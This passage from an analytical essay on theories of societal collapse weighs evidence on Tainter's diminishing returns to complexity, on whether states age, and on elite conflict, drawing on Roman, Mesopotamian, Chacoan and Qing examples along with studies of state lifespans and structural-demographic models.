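Ancient states usually gained new energy by taking other people's harvests, which is how Tainter interprets Rome's conquests. England turned to coal. As its population grew, people cleared the forests for farmland and ran short of firewood, so they reluctantly burned coal, which was dirty and expensive to dig and carry. As the mines got deeper they flooded, and engineers developed the steam engine to pump them out. Coal later made complexity easier to sustain, but at first it was another expensive solution. European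 states also needed luck. Some made their armies ten times larger between 1500 and 1700 and mostly reached a stalemate. Tainter argues that they could never have paid for this rivalry without the produce of other continents and, later, fossil fuels.

Invention works in much the same way, lowering costs or raising benefits for a time, although Tainter argues that research has diminishing returns of its own. The societies he studied were far smaller and simpler than today's. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) notes that modern economies rely on innovation to put off the decline, and gives this as a reason for caution in applying his theory to the present.

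Tainter is less gloomy about the present than many of his readers. He told McKenzie that collapse is not inevitable, that people "muddle through", and that widespread discontent is normal and not a sign of collapse. When oil reached $140 a barrel in 2008, he feared that the end might be coming, but he had not foreseen fracking, which relieved the shortage. He thinks societies can probably adapt to climate change if they can find enough energy to do so, but he worries that a society relying on renewable power may not be able to raise production quickly in an emergency. He also thinks a collapse today would be global and would kill billions of people, because no country is isolated any more and few people can feed themselves.

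### A model of resources and bureaucracy

Tainter drew his curve by hand, and Ugo Bardi, a chemist at the University of Florence, wanted to know whether a simple mechanism would produce it. Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, began with a model of only two quantities, resources (R) and an economy (E) that lives on them. Their description amounts to

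dR/dt = −aRE

dE/dt = aRE − bE

where a and b are constants. The term aRE is production, which depends on how much is left to extract and how much equipment there is to extract it with. The term bE is wear and tear. The economy grows as long as aR is greater than b. If the resources do not renew themselves, R can only fall, so growth must end and the economy must then shrink.

A larger version adds pollution and a "bureaucracy", meaning everyone who produces no goods, including the army, the court and the priests. Bureaucracy helps production a little, for instance by enforcing property rights, but it also drains the economy. In most runs, the decline is faster than the growth. Depending on the starting values, the bureaucracy can disappear before the economy does, which Bardi and his colleagues compare to the feudal West after Rome, or it can outlast the economy, as Constantinople outlasted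 most of its empire.

The model's main addition to Tainter is that the path is hard to reverse. An economy that has shrunk to half its peak size produces less than it did at that size while growing, because its resources are poorer. Halving the bureaucracy during the decline therefore doesn't restore the old prosperity. Byzantium's recovery fits the model because Byzantium lived mainly on farmland, which yields a crop every year, and with renewable resources the model goes through cycles of decline and recovery.

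Bardi and colleagues conclude that their results support Tainter, but their two-part model can be read the other way. Each unit of the economy produces aR, which falls only because the resources run out. Nothing in the equations makes complexity less efficient. If depletion alone can produce Tainter's curve, finding the curve in historical data doesn't show that complexity was to blame. In one of the paper's own examples, American whalers between 1820 and 1880 got less and less sperm oil for the size of their fleet because they had killed so many whales, and simpler ships would have met the same shortage.

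The Roman coinage raises this problem too. Tainter's 1988 book attributes the coins' loss of silver to the cost of government, and Bardi's team was surprised that it never mentions the exhaustion of Rome's silver and gold mines in Spain. If the mines were failing, emperors would have run short of silver even if their spending had stayed constant. The evidence does not settle the matter, because mining collapsed at the same time as the third-century crisis and could have been either a cause or a result of it.

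### Can anyone measure the returns?

Tainter acknowledged in 1988 that he couldn't test his theory with numbers, because none of the ancient societies that collapsed kept the necessary records. *A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience* (2021), a simulation based on his ideas, still describes the evidence on complexity and its changes over time as scarce. When his book came out, critics including the anthropologist Edmund Leach also objected to his handling of complexity, although an article on Resilience argues that such objections do not refute the main thesis.

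Seshat has since made complexity easier to measure, and researchers can test whether more complex states ended sooner. Neither helps much in measuring the benefits of complexity, and the proxies people use for them can mislead. For example, Bardi and colleagues plot Rome's army against the state's income in coin and treat that income as the benefit of complexity, although it was the cost for the peasants who paid the taxes.

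Tainter's modern figures have a different fault. He divides American life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health care and reports that the result fell by nearly 60 per cent between 1930 and 1982. If life expectancy rose from 60 to 75 years while health spending rose from 4 to 10 per cent of income, this index would drop by half, from 15 to 7.5, although people had gained 15 years of life. The index counts the years people would have lived without any doctors as a return on health spending, and it measures the average return, whereas the theory is about the return on the last dollar spent.

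### Can anything count against it?

Tainter can explain a complex society's collapse by saying that its returns on complexity had fallen, and its survival by saying that it found new energy, simplified, or had strong neighbours. Neighbours matter because he holds that collapse can happen only in a power vacuum, since otherwise a rival moves in and governs the survivors.

Tainter's changing account of Byzantium shows how much interpretation this allows. In 1988 he wrote that the eastern empire could not collapse, because Persia would have taken over its land. In 2006 he presented it as a model of survival through simplification. In 2025 he told McKenzie that the empire survived by simplifying, "but that was a collapse". The last description fits his own definition best, since Byzantium lost much of its complexity while the state survived. But it also implies that a society can collapse without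 a power vacuum around it, which contradicts his 1988 argument.

The Maya present a similar problem for Tainter. He argues that collapse is often a way of economizing that benefits ordinary people, yet the southern Maya lowlands lost most of their population. He replies, reasonably, that the dates are uncertain and that many people may have moved away. He also argues that even if the collapse killed much of the population, it could still have been economical in the short run. It is hard to see what archaeological evidence could count against this last claim.

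The theory still has testable implications. Before a collapse, the costs of complexity should rise while its benefits stay flat or fall, and a society with low costs and large reserves should survive an ordinary shock. Each way of escaping collapse should also leave its own evidence, such as a new fuel, lower army pay or a powerful neighbour. A proper test would set in advance how far returns must fall and how soon collapse must follow. Tainter specifies neither, so it is unclear whether the western Roman Empire fits the theory, since it ended nearly two centuries after Diocletian's accession.

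### Harder problems or greedier elites?

Costs can also rise because the people in charge take more, even if the society's problems get no harder. In the worked example, suppose an elite gets 18 per cent of the benefits of complexity but pays only 10 per cent of the costs. The elite does best at C = 324, where it gains 162, compared with 130 at C = 100. Moving from C = 100 to C = 324 cuts everyone else's gain from 370 to 18. The society ends up with the same small reserves as before, although it has met no new problem.

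Some of Tainter's Roman evidence fits this explanation. Rich landowners got the authorities to undervalue their estates, and their poorer neighbours had to make up the difference. By 400 about 20 senatorial families owned most of Gaul and Italy. Septimius Severus raised army pay largely because he had won the throne in a civil war and needed the soldiers' support. But the much larger army of the fourth century did have real invaders to fight.

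In the 2025 interview, Tainter says that most Roman emperors acted rationally most of the time and faced problems that were beyond them. That answers the charge of incompetence but not the charge of greed, since enriching oneself at public expense can be rational. He gives a better reply in the 1988 book, where he argues that costs and benefits matter whether complexity serves everybody or only the rulers, because a repressive state also has to pay for its soldiers and needs somebody to grow their food. This may well be right, but it makes the theory less distinctive. If elites caused the rise in costs, limiting what they took could have saved the society, whereas if the problems themselves became harder, such limits would only have helped for a while.

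Tainter's best example against the greed explanation is a much smaller society, centred on Chaco Canyon in what is now New Mexico. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, farming communities across the surrounding basin shared food, so that places with a good harvest supplied places with a bad one. This worked well while the members' harvests failed at different times. But later members had much the same land and weather as existing ones, so they added people to feed without making the supply any safer. Some communities on good land in the south left at about the time others were putting up large new buildings, and within a few decades the system was gone. The Chacoans left no written records, so we can only infer their motives. But Tainter thinks the centre could not force the outlying communities to stay, so they could leave when membership was no longer worth it to them.

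## Whether older, larger or more complex states fail more often

Tainter never specified how far returns must fall before a society collapses, but his theory implies a pattern across many states. If states keep adding complexity and seldom shed any, their reserves should shrink over time, and an old state should be more likely to end in the next year than a young one. Large or complex states should also end sooner than small or simple ones in similar circumstances. Testing the claim about age requires only start and end dates, while testing the other two also requires figures for territory or complexity.

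### Ageing or bad luck

Engineers and doctors use survival analysis to study how the risk of failure or death changes with age. Downey's *Better Than New* explains it with light bulbs. In 2007, researchers in India switched on 50 new bulbs and checked them every 12 hours until the last one failed, after 2,568 hours. From these records, an engineer can work out whether a bulb that has already burned for 1,000 hours is likely to keep burning for longer than a new one would.

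The calculation relies on the hazard rate. For states, this is the chance that a state ends in a given year, given that it has lasted until then. The share of states still alive at age t is

S(t) = e^(−H(t))

where H(t) is the sum of the yearly hazard rates up to that age. Suppose that one group of states faces a constant hazard of 0.4 per cent a year. In a second group, the hazard rises evenly from 0.1 per cent at the start to 0.7 per cent at year 200 and then stays there.

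| Age | Alive, constant hazard | Alive, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82% | 92% |
| 100 | 67% | 78% |
| 200 | 45% | 45% |
| 300 | 30% | 22% |

The same number of states reached year 200 in both groups, but the others ended at different times. The second group lost few states early on and many later.

Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, titled a 2023 chapter *The Lifespan of Civilizations: Do Societies "Age," or Is Collapse Just Bad Luck?* A rising hazard would mean that something builds up in or around a state over time. If the hazard is constant, knowing a state's age wouldn't help predict its end, just as a restaurant's old glasses are no more likely to be dropped than its new ones. Even then, not every ending would be an accident, because bad government would also produce a constant hazard if it were as common in a state's first century as in its third.

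The hazard could also fall with age. Roman describes an idea, developed by Benoit Mandelbrot and Nassim Taleb, that human ventures age in reverse, so the longer one has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. A standard formula, the Weibull distribution, covers all three cases:

h(t) = (θ/s)(t/s)^(θ−1)

Here s sets the timescale and θ sets the shape. According to lecture notes from Florida State University, the hazard falls with age if θ is below 1, stays constant if θ is 1, and rises if θ is above 1. But no value of θ makes the hazard rise for a while and then stay flat, so a researcher who tried only this formula could miss such a pattern.

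### Conflicting findings on age

In 2011, the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman published the best-known argument that empires fall through bad luck. As Kemp summarises it, Arbesman studied 42 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE and found that an empire's risk of ending did not change with age, so it was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200.

Kemp also mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties, from 221 BCE to 1912 CE, whose lifespans followed a power law. Under a power law, a dynasty's risk of ending falls in inverse proportion to its age, so a 2 per cent risk at age 100 would become 1 per cent at age 200, and a few dynasties should last extremely long. But Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) notes that no Chinese dynasty of the past two thousand years lasted much beyond 300 years. With only 22 cases, it is hard to tell whether lifespans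 follow a power law or have an upper limit.

Scheffer and colleagues analysed far more data: 324 states from MOROS that existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE, and 291 polities from Seshat. In both sets, a state's risk of ending rose for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. They found similar patterns in Europe, China and the early Americas. Kemp, who worked on the study, says in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the pattern remained when the team left out dynasties, which tend to be short because families die out or quarrel over the succession.

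In humans, by contrast, the risk of dying doubles roughly every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives past 100. A state's risk is high after its first two centuries but doesn't keep growing, which is how a few states lasted a thousand years. The title of Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) is therefore misleading. If the risk levels off at 0.7 per cent a year, as in the example above, a state can expect another 143 years on average, whether it is 200 or 500 years old. Scheffer's team describes the result more accurately as a "benefit of youth" that fades.

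Arbesman and Scheffer both find a roughly constant risk for older states. They disagree about young ones, and Arbesman's 42 empires are too few to settle that. The two groups in the table above differ most at around year 100, when 67 per cent of one and 78 per cent of the other survive. Among 42 empires, this would be 28 survivors against 33. Chance commonly shifts such a count by three either way, so Arbesman could easily have missed a real rise in risk. Among 324 states, it would be 217 against 252, a gap about four times what chance usually produces. Kemp also objects that Arbesman's list stops at 600 CE and omits some earlier empires.

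Scheffer's larger sample provides less evidence than its size suggests, because neighbouring states often fell together. The correction for related cases used in the earlier example would reduce the 324 states to the equivalent of about 88 independent ones, and the gap at year 100 would then be only about twice what chance usually produces. The Seshat result adds little independent confirmation because the two databases overlap.

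### States missing from the records

The missing short-lived states are a more serious problem, because their absence can make states seem to age even if they do not. Suppose that every state has a constant 0.4 per cent risk of ending each year. In a database like Seshat, which includes only states that existed at a century mark, that risk will appear to rise from about 0.05 per cent at age 10 to 0.2 per cent at age 50 and 0.4 per cent from age 100 onwards.

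This can't explain the whole finding. It produces a rise only over the first century, but Scheffer and colleagues found that the rise continued through the second. MOROS also doesn't sample at century marks. However, it may also miss brief states, because historians write less about them and Kemp excluded polities whose dates were too uncertain. The rise in the second century is therefore better evidence of ageing than the rise in the first.

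The levelling-off is open to doubt for a different reason, because it may reflect fragile states failing first. Suppose half of all states have a constant annual hazard of 1 per cent and the other half 0.2 per cent. The average hazard starts at 0.6 per cent. By year 200 most of the fragile states have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 0.33 per cent, although no state has become safer. If states differ in this way, each state's hazard could keep rising after year 200 while the average stays flat. But such differences can only lower the average over time, so they can't explain its initial rise.

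Choices about dates affect the results for the oldest states most. Counted from its final separation from the west in 395, the eastern Roman Empire lasted 1,058 years if it ended when the Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453, but 809 if it ended when crusaders sacked the city in 1204. Kemp mentions a third possible end, the great losses of territory to the Arabs in the seventh century, which would shorten its life to about 250 years. Scheffer's team used both early and late estimates to allow for such disputes, but so few states reach a great age that a handful of dating decisions can still change the results a lot.

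### What makes the risk rise

Scheffer's paper lists environmental damage, increasing complexity, growing inequality and extractive institutions as possible reasons for the rise. In the BBC article, Kemp adds conflict within the elite, and disease and violence in crowded cities. Any of these could build up over a century or two and produce the same curve. The data contain only the dates on which states began and ended, so they can show that the risk rises but not why.

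Age is also a poor measure of complexity. Byzantium was older in 800 than in 600, but much simpler. If Tainter is right, its risk of collapse should have fallen after it simplified, and a study that records only age would count those years as evidence about old states in general.

The rise in risk may come from outside the state. New states often appear when their neighbours are too weak to prevent it. As those neighbours recover or new rivals arise, the young state loses its early advantage and its risk rises to the regional norm. Risk would then rise and level off even if the state governed itself as well as before. This explanation fits the phrase "benefit of youth" at least as well as decay does.

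Kemp points to evidence of internal weakening among the first farmers of Neolithic Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest. Shortly before they collapsed, both recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts, a pattern researchers call "critical slowing down". A society that makes up 10 per cent of its remaining losses each year takes about 7 years to recover half of what it lost in a drought. At 2 per cent a year, this takes about 35 years, and the next drought is likely to arrive before the society has recovered.

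The Pueblo crises came in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 CE, on average roughly two centuries apart, which matches the period over which the risk to states increases. This supports the idea that societies lose resilience over time, meaning the capacity to absorb a shock and keep their main functions. The cause is unclear, because soil damage, inequality and rising administrative costs could all slow recovery. Complexity is somewhat less plausible as the general explanation, since the early farmers of Europe had no states or bureaucracies to become too expensive.

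### Do larger states die younger?

Kemp (2025), in *Goliath's Curse*, reports that states lasted 326 years on average, but those larger than a million square kilometres lasted only 155. If a state's risk of ending were the same every year, these averages would imply a yearly risk of about 0.31 per cent for all states and 0.65 per cent for the largest. Individual states lasted from four years (China's Later Han dynasty) to more than a thousand (Byzantium). The averages measure the time until a state ended, and Kemp says that most of these states did not end in societal collapse.

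Noema's *Humanity's Endgame* presents Kemp's interpretation that autocracy and complexity make such states look strong while hiding their weaknesses. The figures also fit Tainter's theory, if larger states are more complex. But size could correlate with short lifespans for several other reasons.

The shorter average lifespan of very large empires may partly reflect how historians divide up the past. They usually treat China under the Han, Tang, Ming and Qing as four very large states, although each took over much the same land and administration. If dynasties like these make up a larger share of the giant empires than of the smaller states, the giants' average lifespan will be lower even if size does no harm. Scheffer's team found that the effect of age remained when they left out dynasties, and the same check would be useful for size.

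Large states can also appear shorter-lived if they are counted as new states after they have grown. MOROS starts a new state with Augustus, so the centuries in which Rome acquired most of its territory belong to the Republic, and the Empire is already huge when it begins. When historians treat a growing state as continuous, the bias runs the other way. An empire has to survive long enough to conquer a million square kilometres, which should raise the average lifespan of empires that large and makes 155 years look even shorter.

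How fast a state expands may matter more than how large it becomes. Alexander the Great conquered the Persian Empire in about a decade, and his own empire broke up soon after his death in 323 BCE. He had united these lands faster than anyone could build a government that could hold them together without him. Such an empire is large but has too little complexity, so its short life would be evidence against Tainter's explanation.

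Large societies are not necessarily autocratic. Independent Media Institute's *Scale raises the ceiling but fiscal foundations determine whether autocracy or democracy* (2026) describes a study of 40 archaeological cases in which population size was only weakly associated with concentrated power. A large population made extreme centralisation possible, but many large societies were not extremely centralised. If autocracy rather than size shortens the lives of empires, researchers need to measure the two separately.

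The average of 326 years also depends on which states are counted. The BBC article cites an average of about 201 years for the polities in CrisisDB. Size seems to be a poor predictor of how badly a crisis goes, since Hoyer, Turchin and others found that neither a society's territory nor its administrative size predicted the consequences of its crisis. That doesn't contradict Kemp, because large states could have more crises without having worse ones, but his averages don't measure how severe their falls were.

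### A test of Tainter on Mesopotamia

The most direct test of Tainter's theory is Thompson's (2004) *Complexity, Diminishing Marginal Returns, and Serial Mesopotamian Fragmentation*, which follows Mesopotamia through repeated rises and falls from 3400 to 1000 BCE, divided into 96 periods of 25 years. Five powers united much of the region in turn: Uruk, Akkad, the Third Dynasty of Ur, Hammurabi's Babylon and the Kassite kingdom. After each, the region broke up into smaller units. Thompson studies this political fragmentation as the outcome. It can happen without the loss of cities or writing, so it is closer to state termination than to collapse.

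He collected eleven variables in four groups.

| Group | Variables |
|---|---|
| Political unity | Whether the region was centralised or fragmented; the size of empires |
| Returns on complexity | Urban population; its growth rate |
| Crises | Economic contraction; incursions by hill and desert peoples; collapse of trade; change of regime |
| Climate | Warm, dry weather; levels of the Tigris and Euphrates; warm, dry weather together with falling rivers |

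Nobody can measure the marginal return on Babylonian government directly, so Thompson used population as a proxy. He reasoned that while investment in complexity yields good returns, people eat well and their numbers grow. As returns fall, families have fewer children, and famine, disease and war kill more people, so growth slows or reverses. Mesopotamia had no censuses, so Thompson added up the political scientist George Modelski's estimates, made roughly century by century, of the population of every city with more than 10,000 people. The total rose until about 2500 BCE, faltered, recovered briefly under the Third Dynasty of Ur, and then fell for about five hundred years before a partial recovery.

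Thompson then used logit regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, such as fragmentation, change with other variables. A larger urban population, a contracting economy, and warm, dry weather together helped to predict fragmentation, but they explained less than 20 per cent of the variation in it. Invasions, trade collapses and changes of regime tended to occur together, and a combined measure of them was associated with low river levels and economic contraction. A similar model explained about 45 per cent of the variation in these crises, but the crises didn't reliably coincide with fragmentation.

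Thompson sees this as fairly strong support for Tainter, because the proxy for returns was associated with fragmentation and the invasions that older historians blamed were not. But he adds that climate seems to have contributed to almost everything, including fragmentation. He also notes that the crises sometimes came shortly before a breakup and sometimes after it, so they may have mattered even though the dates don't match closely enough for the regression to detect a link.

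The support is weaker than Thompson suggests, mainly because of the population proxy. His argument is about growth, but the growth rate showed no significant link to fragmentation. Only the size of the urban population did, with fragmentation more likely when the region's cities held more people. This could still fit Tainter's theory if a crowded region is near the limit of what it can support. But if large populations and shrinking ones can both count as signs of falling returns, the proxy is a weak test of the theory. Thompson also concedes that cause and effect could run the other way, with shrinking cities prompting rulers to centralise. The archaeologist Robert McCormick Adams preferred that explanation when he heard the results.

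A single long period may account for much of the correlation. In Thompson's dating, Mesopotamia was fragmented for the 750 years between Uruk and Akkad, more than half of all the fragmented time in the study. Its cities grew for most of that period, many of them under their own rulers, and this alone would tend to link large urban populations to fragmentation. That pattern looks more like small states succeeding than an overcomplex state failing.

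The 96 periods also contain much less information than 96 independent cases would, because each closely resembles the one before it. The region switched between unity and fragmentation only nine times, and Thompson had at most one set of city sizes per century to spread over four periods. He recognises that the underlying data are uncertain and calls his results highly preliminary. They are compatible with Tainter's theory, but also with climate breaking up states directly or city-states doing well on their own.

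### Complexity as a source of strength

Tainter's critics can also point to evidence that complexity holds large societies together. The nine characteristics that Seshat measures tend to rise together, perhaps because they depend on one another. A large population needs officials, for example, and officials need records and money. A state that cut back one part to save resources might damage the rest.

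*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity in human history* (2022), a later study using Seshat, compared 17 possible causes of growing complexity in more than 100,000 combinations. More productive farming and new military technology, notably iron weapons and cavalry, explained the growth best. If war drives complexity, part of its benefit is protection from conquest, which depends on what neighbours do. A larger army may bring no more security once a rival has one too, but a state that gives it up could be conquered. This result does not refute Tainter, who describes the same trap, but it suggests that a state with poor returns on complexity may still be safer than a simpler rival.

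Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, found that societies tend to gain people and territory first, then improve their record-keeping and economic systems, and only then grow much larger. The team suggests this pattern might help explain some collapses with no obvious outside cause. A society that outgrew its ability to handle information would be in danger because it had too little complexity of the right kind.

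The strongest claim for complexity comes from Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues (2026), in *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies*. In a small community, people cooperate because they know one another and remember who cheated. More intensive farming lets more people live in the same area, so each of them meets more strangers, and personal knowledge is no longer enough. Institutions such as courts and official weights then do the job that reputation did before. From a model of these limits, the team predicted how territory (A) and complexity (C) should grow with population (P):

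A ∝ P^(5/6)

C ∝ P^(1/6)

A society with 64 times as many people as another should have 32 times as much territory and be twice as complex. It would also have twice as many people per square kilometre, so complexity grows in step with density, as the argument about strangers requires. Data on hundreds of polities fit both predictions. *A macroecological theory of social complexity*, an earlier version of the work, tested similar predictions on Seshat data.

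These exponents make Kemp's lifespans harder to use as evidence for Tainter's theory. An empire with ten times the population of its neighbour should have nearly seven times the territory but be only about one and a half times as complex. Giant empires differ from other states much more in size than in complexity, so distance, conquest or succession may have shortened their lifespans more than complexity did.

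But the fit doesn't show that complexity prevents states from breaking up. Large societies with too few institutions may be missing from the data because they fell apart too quickly to leave a record. That would support Sandeford's explanation, but the same pattern would appear if growing states became rich enough to afford more officials. The formula also doesn't measure the cost of government. An empire can go from one thousand tax collectors to ten thousand without creating a new kind of official, so its complexity may hardly change while the burden on taxpayers grows greatly. Tainter and Sandeford could both be right if institutions hold a society together up to some point and cost more than they are worth beyond it.

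### What a decisive test would need

Sandeford's formula offers a way to test both ideas at once. Researchers could compare each state's complexity with the level that the formula predicts for its population. If Tainter is right, states well above the predicted level should end sooner than others. If too little complexity is the greater danger, those well below it should. A standard model for this kind of comparison, named after the statistician David Cox, is

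h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk at each age, each x is a characteristic such as excess complexity or the tax burden, and each b measures how strongly that characteristic raises or lowers the risk. The model could also test whether complexity explains ageing. If rising costs make old states fragile, age should no longer affect the risk once the model includes those costs, but if age still matters just as much, something else is responsible.

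The costs and benefits would have to come from evidence dated well before the state's end, such as tax rates, army pay, grain reserves or the upkeep of canals. Ideally, the people coding this evidence would not know when the state fell, so that hindsight could not influence them. The study would need several observations per century, whereas Seshat has one. It would also need to record how each state ended, because complexity might make a state more likely to split but less likely to be conquered. A study that counted both simply as endings could find no effect.

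The hardest problem may be the small number of cases. If half of all states are overburdened and face a 50 per cent higher yearly risk than the rest, a study needs about 190 independent endings to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If states are as similar to their neighbours as in the earlier example, it needs about 700. Neither Seshat nor MOROS has close to that many. Cliopatria is large enough and records territory, so researchers could already use it to test whether large states are more likely to end, but it has no information on what their governments cost.

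## Inequality and elite conflict as a rival explanation

A state can run out of money while its richest families are richer than ever. If those families pay little tax and fight one another for offices and land, the government may fall even though the society has enough wealth to support it. Two theories treat this kind of conflict as a more important cause of collapse than the cost of complexity. Structural-demographic theory holds that popular hardship, too many contenders for elite positions and weak state finances together produce political breakdown. Kemp's broader theory in *Goliath's Curse* attributes collapse to rulers' power to take what other people produce.

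### How the pressures reinforce one another

The American sociologist Jack Goldstone set out structural-demographic theory in 1991 to explain why early modern states broke down in England, France, Turkey and China. Turchin later wrote it as a set of equations and applied it to societies from ancient Rome to the modern United States. Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Crises Averted*, describe a typical crisis in five stages:

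1. A young state expands, most people have enough land or work, and taxes cover the government's costs.
2. Expansion slows but the population keeps growing. Wages fall, which makes landowners and employers richer.
3. More families can afford to prepare their sons for high office, but the number of offices hardly changes. This is "elite overproduction".
4. The rich use their influence to keep their taxes low, so the government cannot afford to relieve the poor or put down revolts.
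5. An assassination, a riot or a famine sets off a conflict that the state could once have contained.

Poor people seldom bring down a state alone. Goldstone argued that they need leaders from the elite, and elite overproduction supplies people who have money, education and a grievance. He compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly and fairly predictably but nobody can say what will release it.

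The political stress index combines the three pressures by multiplying them:

Ψ = M × E × F

M stands for popular hardship, E for competition within the elite, and F for the state's financial distress. The index multiplies the three, so if each rises by 50 per cent, the index rises to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 times its previous level. An average of the three would rise by only 50 per cent. A fall in one component can also offset much of the rise in the others. If hardship and elite competition both rise by half but financial distress halves, the index rises by only about 12 per cent.

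Researchers choose different measures for different societies. In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, Turchin and Korotayev (2020) calculate M for the United States from wages relative to output per person, the share of people living in cities and the share in their twenties. F is the national debt relative to GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. E rises when income per member of the elite falls or when more of them compete for each government post. If the elite doubles in size while its total income and the number of posts stay the same, E quadruples, because each member gets half as much income and each post attracts twice as many contenders.

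When wages first fall, however, the elite has more income to share, so E goes down and rises only after enough newcomers have joined. This delay could explain why a crisis often follows what later generations remember as a golden age. The American index also depends heavily on wages, because the model estimates the size of the elite from past wages instead of counting its members.

### The Qing dynasty

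In *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China*, Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) measured all three pressures over nearly the whole of the dynasty's rule. China's population grew from about 125 million in 1700 to over 400 million in 1850, while its farmland hardly increased. Land per person fell from about 0.31 to 0.18 hectares between 1766 and 1812.

In Qing China, ambitious families wanted their sons to pass the civil service examinations. In 1691, 2,500 candidates competed for 154 degrees in the metropolitan examination, one of the highest, and 6.2 per cent passed. By 1850, 6,000 candidates were competing for 209 degrees, and the pass rate had fallen to 3.5 per cent. Hong Xiuquan had failed the examinations four times before he led the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, in which more than 20 million people died. Many of the rebellion's other leaders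 had also failed repeatedly.

The government ran a surplus in most years until 1840, when its spending began to outgrow its revenue. To raise money, it sold more than 315,000 degrees between 1820 and 1850. The sales made the competition worse, because they created many title-holders for whom the government had no posts.

The team compared the stress index with the amount of internal war in each of 28 decades. The index accounted for about half the variation in internal war, more than hardship, elite competition or financial distress did separately. It predicted internal war best one decade ahead. Droughts, famines and foreign wars had no significant link with internal war once the analysis included the index.

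This is a more demanding test than a story about a few greedy officials, but the measures make it hard to tell which pressure mattered. The team measured hardship as people per unit of farmland and elite competition as people per top degree awarded. Farmland and degrees grew much more slowly than the population, so both measures mostly follow population growth. If the population quadruples while farmland and degrees stay constant, the product of the two measures, M × E, becomes 16 times as large. The pass rate, which measures competition more directly, fell by less than half. The result is therefore good evidence that China was more violent when it was more crowded, but weaker evidence that frustrated scholars caused the violence.

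The measure of financial distress also has problems. Rebellions cost money, so a deficit can result from internal war as well as cause it. A surplus counts as a negative number, and multiplying by it would make the index fall as hardship rose. Researchers can prevent this by first shifting the scale above zero, but the size of the shift changes how much the deficit affects the index. The ten-year lead is also less secure than it looks, because the team filled gaps in the records by smoothing, which uses figures from later years as well as earlier ones.

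The index also fits the great rebellions better than the end of the dynasty. It peaked in 1840–50, but the dynasty lasted until the revolution of 1911–12. By 1890 the pass rate had recovered to 5.5 per cent, and the pressure on land had begun to ease. Orlandi and his colleagues reply that relief came too late, because stress never returned to its early level and military defeats had discredited the government. That may be so, but something besides the peak in stress has to explain why the dynasty fell about sixty years after it. The revolution was also a state termination, which need not be a collapse.

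### Conquest and civil war in a simulation

The Qing study covers one state, while Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, simulated hundreds of states across Europe, Asia and North Africa from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. His program divides the map into squares of about 25,000 square kilometres. Every two simulated years, states try to take land from their neighbours. A state can annex a square if it can send 20 per cent more warriors there than the owner can. A state's strength declines with distance from its central depot.

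Farmers in each state support a smaller class of warriors. While the state expands, there is room for more warriors. When it can no longer expand, their numbers keep growing, and once they reach 85 per cent of what some region can support, the state splits in two and a civil war begins.

Bennett ran the simulation 32 times. About 30 per cent of the states fell to this internal crisis, and neighbours annexed the rest. All the largest empires fell internally, since few rivals were strong enough to conquer them. A state that started small on an empty plain took about 500 years to reach its first crisis, but states that emerged from a civil war lasted only about 200 years, because they began with a large warrior class.

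These figures come from the simulation, not from a count of real states. Bennett wrote the 85 per cent threshold into the program, so the runs show what would follow if elite crowding caused civil wars, but they are not evidence that it did. The model also leaves out popular hardship and state debt, so it tests only one part of structural-demographic theory.

The simulation reproduces the real map quite well, accounting for 73 per cent of the variation in where large states existed over the 3,000 years. It does so without any rise in the cost of government, and the 200-year lifespans of its states resemble the period over which Scheffer's team found that the risk to real states increased. But a different threshold might fit the map equally well. If the simulated states split when officials' pay reached 85 per cent of revenue, the map could look much the same, and the simulation would seem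 to support Tainter.

### Forecasts and their critics

In February 2010 Turchin predicted in *Nature* that political unrest would probably increase in the United States and western Europe over the following ten years. Collective violence in these countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years, so he was predicting a reversal of the trend. Turchin and Korotayev later checked the forecast against a database of political events. In the United States, riots and anti-government demonstrations became roughly ten times as frequent after 2010, with about five peaceful demonstrations for every riot. Their data ended in 2018, before the mass protests of 2020.

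Turchin's forecast was correct, but it is only weak evidence for his theory because he predicted that instability would rise without saying by how much. If instability had an even chance of rising even if his theory was wrong, the correct forecast can at most double the odds in favour of the theory. If that chance was only one in four, it can at most quadruple them. Unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain, for which nobody had yet built a full model. The same pressures may have caused the rise there, but so may a shared cause such as the financial crisis of 2008. A decade of protests is also much less severe than the end of a state, let alone a collapse.

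Other researchers have seldom tested the theory. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* identifies 35 works mainly about it, of which 16 apply it to a case and only two set out to test it. One of the two is Turchin and Korotayev's check of Turchin's own forecast. Most of the applications report a good fit without specifying what would have counted as a poor one.

Researchers can choose from many indicators, which makes a good fit easier to find. They have measured hardship by land, wages, height and unemployment, and elite competition by degrees, university enrolments, millionaires and votes in Congress. Choosing among four measures for each of the three pressures gives 64 possible indices, and at least one of them will probably rise before a crisis. Defenders reply that an index has to suit the society, because wages are a poor measure of hardship where most people farm.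 Orlandi and his colleagues also tested their choice of land per person as the measure for Qing China. Wages there moved in much the same way, and using them instead made little difference to the result.

Turchin and Korotayev concede that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular because he had built the theory from some of the same cases. They reply that researchers have since examined about twenty crises with new data, and that geologists and astronomers also test theories on past events. This is a fair defence of using the past, but a list of twenty crises leaves out the societies that avoided one.

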